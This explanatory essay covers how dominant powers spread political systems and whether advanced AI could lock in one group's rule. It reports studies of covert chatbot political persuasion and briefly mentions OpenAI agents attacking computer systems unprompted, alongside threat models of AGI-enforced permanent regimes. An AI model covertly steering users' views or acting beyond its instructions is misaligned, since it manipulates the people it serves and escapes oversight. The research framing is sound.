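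In *Making Waves* (2014), the political scientist Kurt Weyland argues that many waves of regime change are driven by people who hastily give too much weight to a recent, striking success abroad and overlook how their own country differs. Parisians overthrew their king in three days in February 1848, and crowds in Vienna and Berlin rose up within a month. Almost all the revolutions that followed had failed by the end of 1849. Weyland found that later waves spread more slowly but succeeded more often, because parties and trade unions had leaders who could judge whether conditions at home were right.

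One success is weak evidence that a political system works. Suppose a foreign official thinks a system is equally likely to raise a country's chance of a good decade from 30 to 40 percent or to have no effect. After seeing one good decade, the official should raise the probability that the system works from 50 to 57 percent. To reach 90 percent, the official would need to see eight good decades in a row, far more than the roughly four years that admirers of Nazi Germany had seen.

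Elites were also selective about what they copied. In *Assault on Democracy* (2021), Weyland argues that most conservative leaders between the wars feared fascist movements almost as much as communist ones, so they set up ordinary dictatorships rather than fascist ones. Brazil's president, Getúlio Vargas, made himself dictator in 1937 and suppressed the country's fascist party within months. King Carol II of Romania took full power in 1938 and had the leader of the fascist Iron Guard killed the same year. Both men borrowed some fascist methods but did not want to share power with a mass movement.

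Ikenberry and Kupchan expected liberal ideas to take root abroad more easily than Nazi ones because of the moral appeal of liberalism. The rarity of full fascism is consistent with this, but the number of elites who gave up on democracy isn't. Germany also had sources of influence other than emulation. Gunitsky notes that it supported fascist movements abroad, extended its economic power, and later used violent coercion.

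If AI gave one country several years of spectacular growth, foreign elites might copy its institutions before anyone knew whether those institutions had caused the growth. They might also copy only the parts they liked. A president who wanted to weaken the courts, for example, could point to any successful country where the courts were weak.

### Leaders and students who went abroad

Governments have long hoped to influence foreign elites by educating them. VoxEU's *The Alma Mater effect* mentions both America's Fulbright Program and Moscow's International Lenin School, which trained foreign communists. Spilimbergo (2006), in *Foreign Students and Democracy*, tested the idea with UNESCO records of where students from each country had gone since 1950. Foreign students numbered more than two million by 2002, but that was only about one person in 3,000 worldwide. The basic equation is

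D(t) = aD(t − 5) + bS(t − 5) + cH(t − 5) + controls

where D is how democratic the home country is in year t, S is the number of its students abroad as a share of its population, and H is the average level of democracy in the countries hosting them. If 60 percent of a country's students went to full democracies, which score 1, and the rest went to complete dictatorships, which score 0, H would be 0.6. The controls include fixed differences between countries, trends common to the whole world and the general level of education.

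The level of democracy in the countries where students studied predicted democracy at home on three different indices, while the results for the number of students abroad were mixed. The relationship remained when Spilimbergo controlled for income and for how democratic a country's trading partners were, or left out socialist countries. *Democracy and Foreign Education*, a later version of the paper, reports stronger results for small countries. If the effect is real, it could also work for an autocratic leader, because students who went to less democratic countries would tend to bring less democratic ideas home.

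Students might choose democratic countries because they expect their own to become democratic. Chileans started going to more democratic countries in the early 1980s, about five years before the Pinochet regime ended. Spilimbergo checked whether democracy at home predicted where students went and found no clear relationship on two of the indices and a weak one on the third. H also rises when the host countries become more democratic, even if no student changes destination, so some of the apparent effect of education might come from regional waves of democratization that reach the host countries first.

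Gift and Krcmaric (2017), in *Who Democratizes?*, studied national leaders instead. They think Western education can make leaders prefer democracy and give them foreign contacts that change what they stand to gain from it. According to their summary, *Say You’re Leading a Country. Does Having a Western Education Matter?*, they collected the educational records of more than 500 leaders who had held power for at least three years in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Leaders who had studied in the United States or Britain were about four times as likely to preside over a transition to democracy as others who inherited a similar political situation.

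Countries that are ready for reform may be more likely to choose Western-educated leaders. To deal with this, Gift and Krcmaric looked at leaders who took over after their predecessor died in office of natural causes, and still found the difference. Such deaths make the timing of the change close to random, but not the choice of successor, because a ruling party that wants reform can still pick the candidate with an American degree.

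Democratisation may remain unlikely even after a fourfold increase in its chances. If a leader without a Western education had a 5 percent chance of presiding over a transition, a Western-educated one would have a 20 percent chance, so four out of five would still not preside over one. Bashar al-Assad did part of his medical training in London, succeeded his father, who died of natural causes in 2000, and became one of the century's most brutal dictators. Pol Pot, who led the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, had studied in Paris. *Western Promises?* (2026), a research review, notes that writers credit Western education with producing democratic reformers and blame it for training dictators and elitist technocrats.

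### Whether AI models carry their makers' politics

An AI model can bring a foreign country's ideas to millions of people at home, whereas a student usually has to travel to absorb them. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues tested whether models differ politically by having a range of them describe thousands of prominent political figures and then rate how favourable each description was. Western and non-Western models rated figures involved in geopolitical conflicts differently, and the same model gave different ratings in English and in Chinese. Western models also differed from one another on subjects such as inequality and inclusion.

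These differences need not be deliberate. Models learn from people's writing, and Chinese and English writers tend to discuss different things and judge them differently. Developers then train the model to prefer some kinds of answer, and in China they also have to obey censorship laws. The American government's tests of DeepSeek found effects that favoured Beijing, but the political slant of a model's answers doesn't always match its developers' views.

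A foreign country that adopted American AI in 2025, for example, would not have been importing the politics of the American government, or always those of the developer's owner. That year the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the answers of 24 models to political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, thought that nearly all the models leaned left on most of the questions. Only one developer's models were seen as leaning further left than those of xAI, the company of Elon Musk, a prominent supporter of Donald Trump.

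Owners can try to change this. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Such a change requires very few people, which is relevant to premise 1, but users noticed this one almost at once.

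### Whether a model could change its users' minds

AI can be very persuasive in an open argument. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on more than 19,000 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. In an experiment described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, Trump supporters talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris and moved almost four points towards her.

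A company or government that wanted to spread its views quietly would have to work differently. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and gave Americans four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

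| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The range for covert persuasion includes zero, so the change in support for the payment could be due to chance. The effect was smaller partly because four in ten people in the covert group never received the message, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did bring up basic income, it also typically used only 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

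The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but their views changed no more. People in the covert group were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, although they didn't use it less during the experiment.

The experiment could overstate or understate how persuasive chatbots are. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to use the chatbot often, both of which should have made persuasion easier. But they also gave the chatbot restrained instructions, didn't train it specially to persuade, and told participants that they might see persuasive information. The experiment lasted only eight weeks, while people might use one assistant for years.

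More powerful models might be more persuasive, but perhaps not by much. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report from a study of 19 models that persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in a model's computing power. If that trend continued, a model with a thousand times the computing power would move opinion by about 5 points more. Users would still have to start a political conversation. In one week of September 2026, elections and voting came up in only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude.

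Ikenberry and Kupchan's theory concerns elites, however, so ordinary voters may be the wrong people to study. Voters rarely start conversations with a model about policy, but a civil servant might ask one to draft a data protection law. The model could base the draft on American or Chinese law without arguing for its maker's system, and a busy official might accept most of it.

Unlike voters, officials also know their subject, can compare several models, and can ask outside experts to test a model before they rely on it. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in a model's answers, so an audit could detect it. This protection would weaken if one country's models were so far ahead that a government had no adequate alternative, because it might then keep using a model it knew to be biased. The experiment with voters can't show how much such a model would change the laws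 that officials write.

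## How long a dominant position lasts

A system that has spread to dozens of countries can still disappear from most of them, which would make premise 6, that the result lasts, false. Interwar democracy is a discouraging precedent. *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years* (Cornell, Møller and Skaaning, 2017) identified 44 separate periods of democratic government between 1918 and 1939, counting any country whose leaders had to win competitive elections. Twenty-seven of them, or 61 percent, broke down before 1939.

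In Europe and Britain's former settler colonies, the 12 countries with at least ten years of electoral democracy before the First World War all kept it through the Great Depression. Of the 15 without that experience, 12 lost their democracy. Sweden and Finland kept theirs, as did Czechoslovakia until Germany began to dismember the country in 1938.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1991) counted democracies over a longer period. Their number fell from about 29 at the height of a first wave of democratization to 12 in 1942, a 59 percent loss, and after a second wave from 36 in 1962 to 30 in 1975, a 17 percent loss. Both losses are net of countries that became democracies in the same period. The first also includes stable democracies that Germany conquered, such as Norway and the Netherlands.

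### Democratic overstretch

Gunitsky calls this pattern "democratic overstretch" and compares it to a stock market bubble. A hegemonic shock gives many countries strong but temporary reasons to reform at the same time. Some of them can start holding free elections but will have trouble continuing, because they lack the conditions that help a democracy survive, such as an established middle class, a stable economy or cooperation between ethnic groups.

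When a dominant power weakens, its opponents can have little time to act. After Japan defeated Russia in 1905, Russia was too weak to rescue the shah of Iran, and a broad alliance there won a constitution in 1906. By 1907 Russia had recovered enough to intervene on the monarchy's side, and the alliance was breaking up. Surviving autocrats also learn from the defeats of others. After Zambia's president lost an election in 1991, other African rulers began to advise one another on how to hold elections without losing them.

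A wave of democratization can increase the number of democracies even if most attempts fail. Suppose ten countries have the conditions to keep democracy and a shock persuades thirty to try it. Two-thirds of the attempts will fail, but the world may still end up with ten more democracies.

Gunitsky applies the idea only to democratic waves. In the roundtable by Hyde and colleagues, Lascurettes argues that most of the same causes should weaken other systems too, since a dictatorship can also lose its foreign sponsor or take power in a country that doesn't suit it. Gunitsky answers that this didn't happen in the waves he studied, because foreign armies overturned the fascist governments and force kept the communist ones in place. Either way, how long an imposed system lasts often depends on how long the leading power stays dominant.

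### Why dominant powers decline

Leading powers have mostly declined because rivals copied their technology, their commitments cost too much, other states allied against them, a new ruler changed course, or their own side split. Britain is the standard example of a power whose rivals copied it. Its share of the world's manufacturing fell from about a third in 1870 to about a seventh in 1913, after Germany and the United States adopted and improved on its methods.

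Spain had silver from the Americas in the sixteenth century, but its wars from the Netherlands to the Mediterranean cost more than the silver brought in. King Philip II stopped paying his lenders in 1575. The next year unpaid Spanish soldiers mutinied and sacked Antwerp, which pushed provinces that had stayed loyal into an alliance with the rebels.

Napoleon controlled most of continental Europe by 1810. After he lost most of his army in Russia in 1812, Prussia and Austria, which he had pressed into alliances, joined Russia, Britain and Sweden against him. Their armies entered Paris in March 1814.

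Succession contributed more to the Soviet Union's collapse than any foreign army did. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and their colleagues then chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was only 54. *Russia's Road to Autocracy* (2021) argues that Gorbachev, rather than a failing economy or weakening institutions, triggered the change of regime. Gunitsky thinks Gorbachev was trying to modernise communism in order to save it. The two explanations are hard to separate, because Gorbachev might not have tried reform if the economy had been growing, but another leader could have tolerated stagnation for years.

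The Mongol Empire was probably the strongest military power in the world when its ruler, Möngke, died in 1259. Two of his brothers fought a four-year war for the throne, and the empire broke into four states that often fought one another. A dominant power can therefore break up even without a rival of similar strength.

### The argument that AI could remove these causes

Rulers have always died eventually, and they have always had to work through people with interests of their own. Advanced AI might remove both limits. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky lists this idea as a weak point in his argument that this century could be the most important in history, and calls his treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues for it in much more detail. It concludes that if most of the world's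 economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years.

A feature of the world is locked in once the range of its possible long-run outcomes has become much smaller. A locked-in society could therefore keep changing, but only within narrow limits.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill looks for path-dependent outcomes, meaning ones that could easily have been different had earlier events gone another way. He focuses on those that would also last for much of civilisation's future and predictably make it better or worse. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but always leaves the ball in one slot. He guesses that the variance in how good the future might be will fall by about a third this century,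 mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control.

The argument offers a remedy for each of the usual causes of decline.

| Cause of decline | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|
| Rivals copy the technology | The leader detects and stops foreign projects, or there is little left to invent |
| Commitments cost too much | Machines guard and govern other countries more cheaply than people |
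| Other states combine | The leader is stronger than all of them together |
| A new ruler changes course | The ruler doesn't die, or leaves behind an AI that enforces the ruler's wishes |
| The leader's own side splits | An AI enforces whatever the founders agreed |

These remedies work only if AI can preserve a founder's values exactly, its enforcers neither age nor defect, and no outsider can interfere.

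### Preserving a founder's wishes

A hegemon that wanted to preserve a constitution could train an AGI to understand it, with the goal of enforcing it, and store copies of the AGI's parameters in several places. People's memories fade and their children disagree with them, but a damaged digital copy can be restored from the others. Suppose there are five copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and the hegemon compares them annually and restores the version that most of them share. The original would be lost only if at least three copies failed in the same year, which would happen about once in 100,000 years. With eleven copies, the original would be lost about once in two billion years.

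Those figures depend on the copies failing independently. A saboteur who could reach all of them, or a fault in the software that compares them, would make the extra copies much less useful. Still, storage is the easiest part of the problem, and applying an old text to a new situation is harder.

MacAskill suggests that the hegemon could periodically reload the original AGI to check that later versions, which would learn and change as they worked, still had the same goals. He likens this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means. But Madison and Hamilton disagreed about its meaning. In 1791, four years after both signed it, Hamilton thought it allowed Congress to create a national bank and Madison thought it didn't. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating one.

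To remain stable, an institution may need only a single interpreter whose decisions are final. An AGI could fill that role, and reloading the same version would produce more consistent answers than a human interpreter such as James Madison gave. The institution would then last, though perhaps not in a form its founders would have liked.

Another weakness of the check is that an AGI stored in 2040 would know nothing about the world of 2540. It would have to learn a great deal before it could judge whether its successors had gone wrong, and that learning might change its goals. Checking every few months would keep each change small, but hundreds of them could still add up.

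### Enforcers who don't age or defect

Machines wouldn't mutiny over unpaid wages, as Spanish soldiers did. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AGI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone. A ruler might also be able to design the next generation of citizens, most of whom would probably be AI systems, to support the regime, which would then have little need for secret police.

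Stalin may be a poor choice of ruler to copy. He had many of his fellow revolutionaries killed, and his copies would inherit his suspicion of colleagues. Every copy would want Stalin to be in charge, but each might consider itself the real Stalin. Copies of an AGI trained to serve someone else would avoid that problem, but if the original wasn't reliably obedient, the copies wouldn't be either.

Even with perfect enforcers, the founders could turn on one another, which is how most dictators fall. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed only 32. AI police and soldiers would make uprisings much harder but could make coups easier.

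The founders would have good reasons to stay together while they were taking power, but they would have less in common afterwards. Gunitsky similarly describes coalitions splitting once they have brought down a regime. 80,000 Hours points out that most powerful people today have an interest in preventing extreme power concentration, because they might lose out to their rivals. Most of the founders would have the same interest, since they could expect one of the others to end up with the most power.

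The founders could try to settle this in advance by having an AGI enforce their agreement. MacAskill proposes something similar for treaties between countries. All the parties would need to confirm that the police and military AI was loyal to the agreement and not secretly to one of them, which would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally than anyone has now. If this worked, no founder could overrule the agreement, and the group would stay united, but it would have given up some of its power to an AI.

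### A world without outside rivals

Tokugawa Japan is perhaps the best historical evidence that a regime lasts longer when outsiders leave it alone. The shoguns restricted contact with foreigners from the 1630s and kept the country largely at peace for two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced Japan to open its ports, and the last shogun lost power within fifteen years. The regime also had serious domestic problems, but it had survived those for a long time.

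A world hegemon would have no foreign military to fear. MacAskill adds that regimes could also become permanent without a hegemon if defence became much easier than attack. Several governments might then make themselves impossible to remove at home, while none could conquer the others. North Korea's rulers, who have nuclear weapons and tightly control their population, already have a weak version of this. So AI could lock in a small group's rule over one country even if the group never gained influence abroad.

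Defensive advantages have never been permanent, though. Castles protected their owners until others built better cannons. MacAskill's answer is "technological maturity", the point at which society has discovered essentially everything it could, so no new weapon can end the advantage. Nobody knows how far away that point is, or whether a regime that feared new inventions would allow the research needed to reach it. Very rapid AI progress might bring it closer, but would also produce many dangerous inventions.

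A regime wouldn't need all the means of permanent rule at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can probably hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government had a 90 percent chance of surviving each term, it would have about a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten, which total 10,230 years.

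But it would almost certainly fall in the end, because it would face the same 10 percent risk each term. To have a good chance of never falling, it would have to reduce the risk from one term to the next as well as lengthen the terms. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved each term, the chance of never falling would be about 81 percent. For human rulers, the risk tends to rise with age, because their followers start looking for a successor. AI might reverse that trend. A government that ruled for even a few centuries would matter enormously to the people living under it, whether or not it reached escape velocity.

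### Rulers who last and institutions that last

Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, tried hard to bind his successor. He chose Prince Juan Carlos in 1969, had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles, and assured Spaniards that everything was tied up, and well tied. Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections in June 1977 with Juan Carlos's support. An AGI loyal to Franco's principles might have stopped Juan Carlos, and Finnveden and colleagues think AI could prevent this kind of failure.

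MacAskill expects many rulers, though not all, to want such an enforcer, because keeping power helps people protect whatever they value. Fascists and believers in democracy, for example, may each fear that the other side will take over later. Longer lives would strengthen the motive, since rulers could expect to enjoy the results themselves. Rulers might also introduce mass surveillance for a respectable reason, such as preventing biological attacks, and then find it useful for staying in office.

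However, a ruler who expected to live for centuries would have less reason to make the rules permanent. Permanent rules would also bind the ruler, which dictators seldom want. Such a ruler would probably secure personal control and leave everything else open. The ruler might even decide to give up power. MacAskill accepts this possibility but thinks a dictator would be less likely to reconsider than other people, because a dictator would not need to listen to anyone who disagreed.

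A group's rule can last for a different length of time than the institutions it creates. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, but from 1978 it replaced much of its planned economy with markets. Napoleon's rule ended after his defeat at Waterloo in 1815, yet parts of western Germany kept his civil code until 1900, and Belgian law still draws on it. People there were used to the code and found it useful, so they kept it without French soldiers to enforce it.

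A small group that secured only its own position could later change its mind about the system it had spread to other countries, and change that system. If it instead built an AGI to enforce a constitution, those countries could remain under the same system after every member of the group had died or lost interest. MacAskill cares more about lasting values than about lasting regimes, and suggests that the American founders' values may turn out to have this kind of lasting influence. If the United States developed superintelligence first and built liberal principles into the institutions that AGI enforced, the founders' ideas from 1787 could shape the very distant future.

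Many of the US founders' principles have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries, but Americans have amended the Constitution 27 times, and they fought a civil war before abolishing the slavery it had protected. They could abolish it lawfully because the original text included an amendment procedure. An AGI that faithfully enforced the same constitution without that procedure would have kept slavery in place.

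## Whether one group's lead could be good for the rest

Some people want a particular group to gain a large lead in AI because they expect someone to gain one and think others would use it worse. The best-known proposal is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He called for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would get ahead by securing the AI supply chain, expanding quickly and denying adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its military superiority to put pressure on other countries, and would offer them a share of AI's benefits in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

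The entente would put much of premise 5 into practice on purpose, with coercion in reserve and subsidy and trade preference in front. The case for it has four parts:

- Somebody will gain a large lead in powerful AI.
- Democracies, which answer to voters and courts, would use the lead more safely than dictatorships.
- Other countries will accept the coalition's offer.
- The coalition can keep control of its AI while it races.

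Amodei doesn't expect AI to favour democracy by default. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) quotes him as saying that American policymakers once believed trade would make China more liberal, and "that very much didn't happen". He also expects each generation of AI to help build the next, so whoever is ahead may become very hard to catch.

In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, kept the plan but worried much more about the people who would carry it out. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the group most likely to misuse AI to seize power. Democracies with advanced AI came second, ahead of other undemocratic countries with large data centres and of AI companies, including his own. He compared armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He wrote that they should use AI for defence in every way except those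 that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He considered autonomous weapons a harder case, because democracies may need them against an invader, but a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also wanted an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity.

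By June 2026, Amodei had proposed terms for joining the coalition. Under *Policy on the AI Exponential*, members would share chips, defend one another, reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Ideally the whole world would eventually join, but non-members would still go without the chips.

### The argument for a single decision-maker

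Bostrom's argument for concentrating power doesn't depend on who holds it. In *What is a Singleton?* he points out that a world with one decision-maker at the top would have no arms races, because that decision-maker would have no rivals. His *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) adds the danger of technologies that are both easy to make and very destructive. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Ordinary governments could not have protected cities from everyone who owned those things. Bostrom thinks that surviving such a discovery might take extremely effective policing and strong global governance, though he acknowledges that both could be abused.

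Suppose 20 governments and companies own a technology that could cause a global catastrophe, and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of releasing it. The chance of a catastrophe is almost 10 percent each year and more than 99 percent over 50 years. With a single owner, the chance over 50 years would be 22 percent, which is much lower but still dangerous.

This is a good argument for coordination but a weaker one for letting one country or company pull ahead. Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world republic, and a treaty with real powers of inspection might contain one dangerous technology without anyone ruling the world. The entente's supporters would answer that governments have never agreed to anything that strong, but that a coalition with superior AI could enforce such a treaty.

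### If nobody keeps control

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the assumption that the winner of a race to AGI would control it. He argues that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He expects that if the West races, China will too, and both will neglect safety. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race because both sides would lose, whichever built AGI first.

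How dangerous AGI would have to be before a government should prefer not to race depends on the alternative to racing. Suppose a government values leading at 100, living under its rival's lead at 10, an agreement under which neither builds AGI at 60, and losing control of AGI at 0. Suppose also that it has a 70 percent chance of winning a race. If the winner were sure to keep control, racing would be worth 73 on average, more than the agreement's 60. Once the chance of losing control passes about 18 percent, the agreement is better. In 2023 Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent, but his estimate included misuse and war as well as loss of control.

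If the rival will race regardless, stopping would hand it the lead, an outcome worth 10 at most. Racing then looks better at any risk short of certainty, provided the risk is the same whoever wins. The disagreement between Amodei and Tegmark is therefore partly about whether China would stop. Tegmark doesn't think a halt by both countries requires much trust. He argues that neither Washington nor Beijing gains by letting its own companies build something that would remove it from power, so each would forbid it out of self-interest, and they could then press other countries to do the same. In the example, self-interest is enough only if both governments put the chance of losing control above 40 percent. Below that, a government whose rival had stopped would do better to carry on alone.

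Tegmark would have countries develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI for specific purposes such as designing drugs or driving cars. AGI would have to wait until its developers could show, with numbers, that it was safe, as drug companies and aircraft makers already must for their products. He thinks tool AI would provide most of the benefits anyway. A commenter on his essay suggested that the real disagreement was over whether losing control of AI or living under permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger. That seems right, and people who are more afraid of authoritarian rule will accept considerable risk of losing control of AI.

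Amodei has since moved some way towards Tegmark's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress after AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being told to. His plan is to place outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinate among companies in democracies, and finally try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He still opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

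According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Most estimates put that lead at less than a year. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince Beijing that the Americans were serious, and resume slowly if China was determined to race. If he is right about the time needed, the democracies can't both stay ahead by their own efforts and be confident of keeping control.

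### Whom a democracy answers to

The coalition's leading member might not remain a democracy. Current Affairs, an American magazine, attacked Amodei's picture of good democracies holding off bad autocracies, objecting that he was helping to arm the military of a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission.

Amodei accepts that safeguards are eroding in some democracies, and suggests new ones. Governments could not use autonomous weapons at home, and courts or legal panels could hold an off switch for them. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. History is also somewhat reassuring, since the dozen or so countries with long experience of democracy before the First World War stayed democratic through the Great Depression. But those governments needed soldiers and taxpayers,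 and Amodei's safeguards would have to be in place before a leader could govern without needing either group.

Even if the safeguards worked perfectly, they would mainly protect the leader's own citizens. Britain had an elected parliament and independent courts in 1900, yet it governed almost 300 million Indians who had no vote in its elections. Foreigners can't remove an American president, and an American court has little reason to hear their complaints. Voters may restrain their government abroad if they dislike wars or sympathise with the people on the other side. This restraint is an advantage over a dictatorship, but it is much weaker than the control voters have at home.

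The same test should apply to other possible leaders. A Chinese official might argue that China has fought no major war since 1979 and seldom demands political reform in return for its money. But if China became dominant, neither foreigners nor Chinese voters could hold it to that record. A company's leaders answer to a board, to shareholders and to their own government, none of which represents the rest of the world. Accountability is therefore a reason to trust a dominant democracy a little more than the others, but not a reason to want a democracy to dominate.

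### Why China might refuse

China objected to coalitions like this one in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. A Chinese state newspaper made much the same criticism of the members of Pax Silica.

The offer would be hard for Beijing to accept even if it came without any insults. Corr, who supports the plan, describes it in two steps. First, China would receive AI's civilian benefits if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, so that citizens could learn about democracy and build a movement strong enough to achieve it. Chinese leaders can also read Corr's description, and they have little reason to take the first step if they know the second is meant to remove them from power.

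*Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei described it as a "grave danger". Bauschard raises a worse possibility, that China might attack Taiwan or sabotage American projects because it fears that an overwhelming American lead would soon leave it unable to act.

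Countries can also accept the benefits a leading coalition offers and go on competing with it. Amodei compared his proposed offer to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953. Under that programme, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in return for promises of peaceful use. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a Canadian-supplied reactor with heavy water from the United States. Access to AI over the internet would be easier to withdraw than a reactor, so the coalition could enforce its terms better than Eisenhower's successors did, but the countries that joined would also be more dependent on it.

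A defender of the entente can reply that it doesn't need China, because a coalition of most other countries could contain the rest. Amodei regards that as an acceptable second best. He also wants talks with Beijing to continue alongside export controls, as talks with Moscow did in the Cold War. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout that period, and the two superpowers still agreed on their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. But the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles by then, and it had rejected the Baruch plan in 1946, when it had no bomb. China may likewise be more willing to accept limits as an equal than as the loser of a race. If so, the entente would make the agreement its supporters eventually hope for harder to get.

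### The kind master

Even if a democratic coalition wins, keeps control of its AI, stays democratic, and treats everyone generously, the philosopher Philip Pettit would still object. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and nothing forces it to consider the other's interests. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because this treatment depends on the master staying kind. The slave has to watch the master's moods and avoid giving offence. Pettit later applied the idea to relations between states.

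Anthropic's foreign customers were in a mild version of this position in June 2026, when a US government order cut them off from the company's best models for less than three weeks. Few suffered much harm, but they could not vote on the decision or contest it in court, and the same official could cut them off again.

Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think Pettit focuses too much on whether interference is possible and too little on how likely it is. If a powerful country will almost certainly leave its neighbours alone, they say, the neighbours are nearly as free as if it couldn't interfere. Pettit answers that people could then make themselves freer by flattering the powerful into leaving them alone, which looks more like servility than freedom. This is a strong answer, but if somebody is going to dominate, a kind master is still much better than a cruel one,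 and a country might reasonably accept some domination to avoid a war or an engineered pandemic. Pettit's objection is strongest if there is a way to prevent anyone from dominating.

Amodei's promise that coalition members would keep full authority over their own affairs answers the objection only formally. A member could pass any laws it liked and still depend on American goodwill if every frontier developer were American.

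### The alternatives and what they require

Pettit describes two remedies for domination. The weaker party can become strong enough to defend itself, or both parties can come under rules that the stronger one can't change alone. The main alternatives to a deliberate lead rely on one or both of these remedies.

| Arrangement | What the leader gives up | What others have to do | What could undo it |
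|---|---|---|---|
| Several balanced powers | Its chance of dominance | Obtain comparable AI and keep their own industry and armed forces | One power pulls ahead |
| A multinational project | Sole ownership of its best AI | Pay, share secrets and close rival projects | A member copies the AI and leaves |
| AI that refuses to subjugate countries | The power to overrule its own AI | Check that nobody can retrain or replace the AI | A hidden fault or a stronger AI |
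| Agreed limits on capability | Progress beyond the limit | Accept the same limit and allow inspection | Secret training |

Davidson lists the costs and benefits of the balanced arrangement in his Forethought essay on middle powers, and admits he may be biased because he lives in Britain. If the United States dominated the world and its political system failed, the failure would be global. Strong middle powers would prevent that, and he thinks several of them have sturdier democracies than America does. They would also want the United States to remain a free-market democracy, because they would like a reliable ally and several companies competing to sell them AI. Different countries could try different institutions, and together they might press the United States and China to slow down. He adds that when many parties bargain, they tend to appeal to shared norms, which makes their agreements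 more ethical.

However, Davidson expects a world with more powers to have a higher risk of war and more reckless competition, such as racing to build dangerous technology or handing control to AI that doesn't share human goals. Weapons that favour the attacker, such as engineered diseases, would be harder to contain. Convincing middle powers that superintelligence is coming might also bring it sooner.

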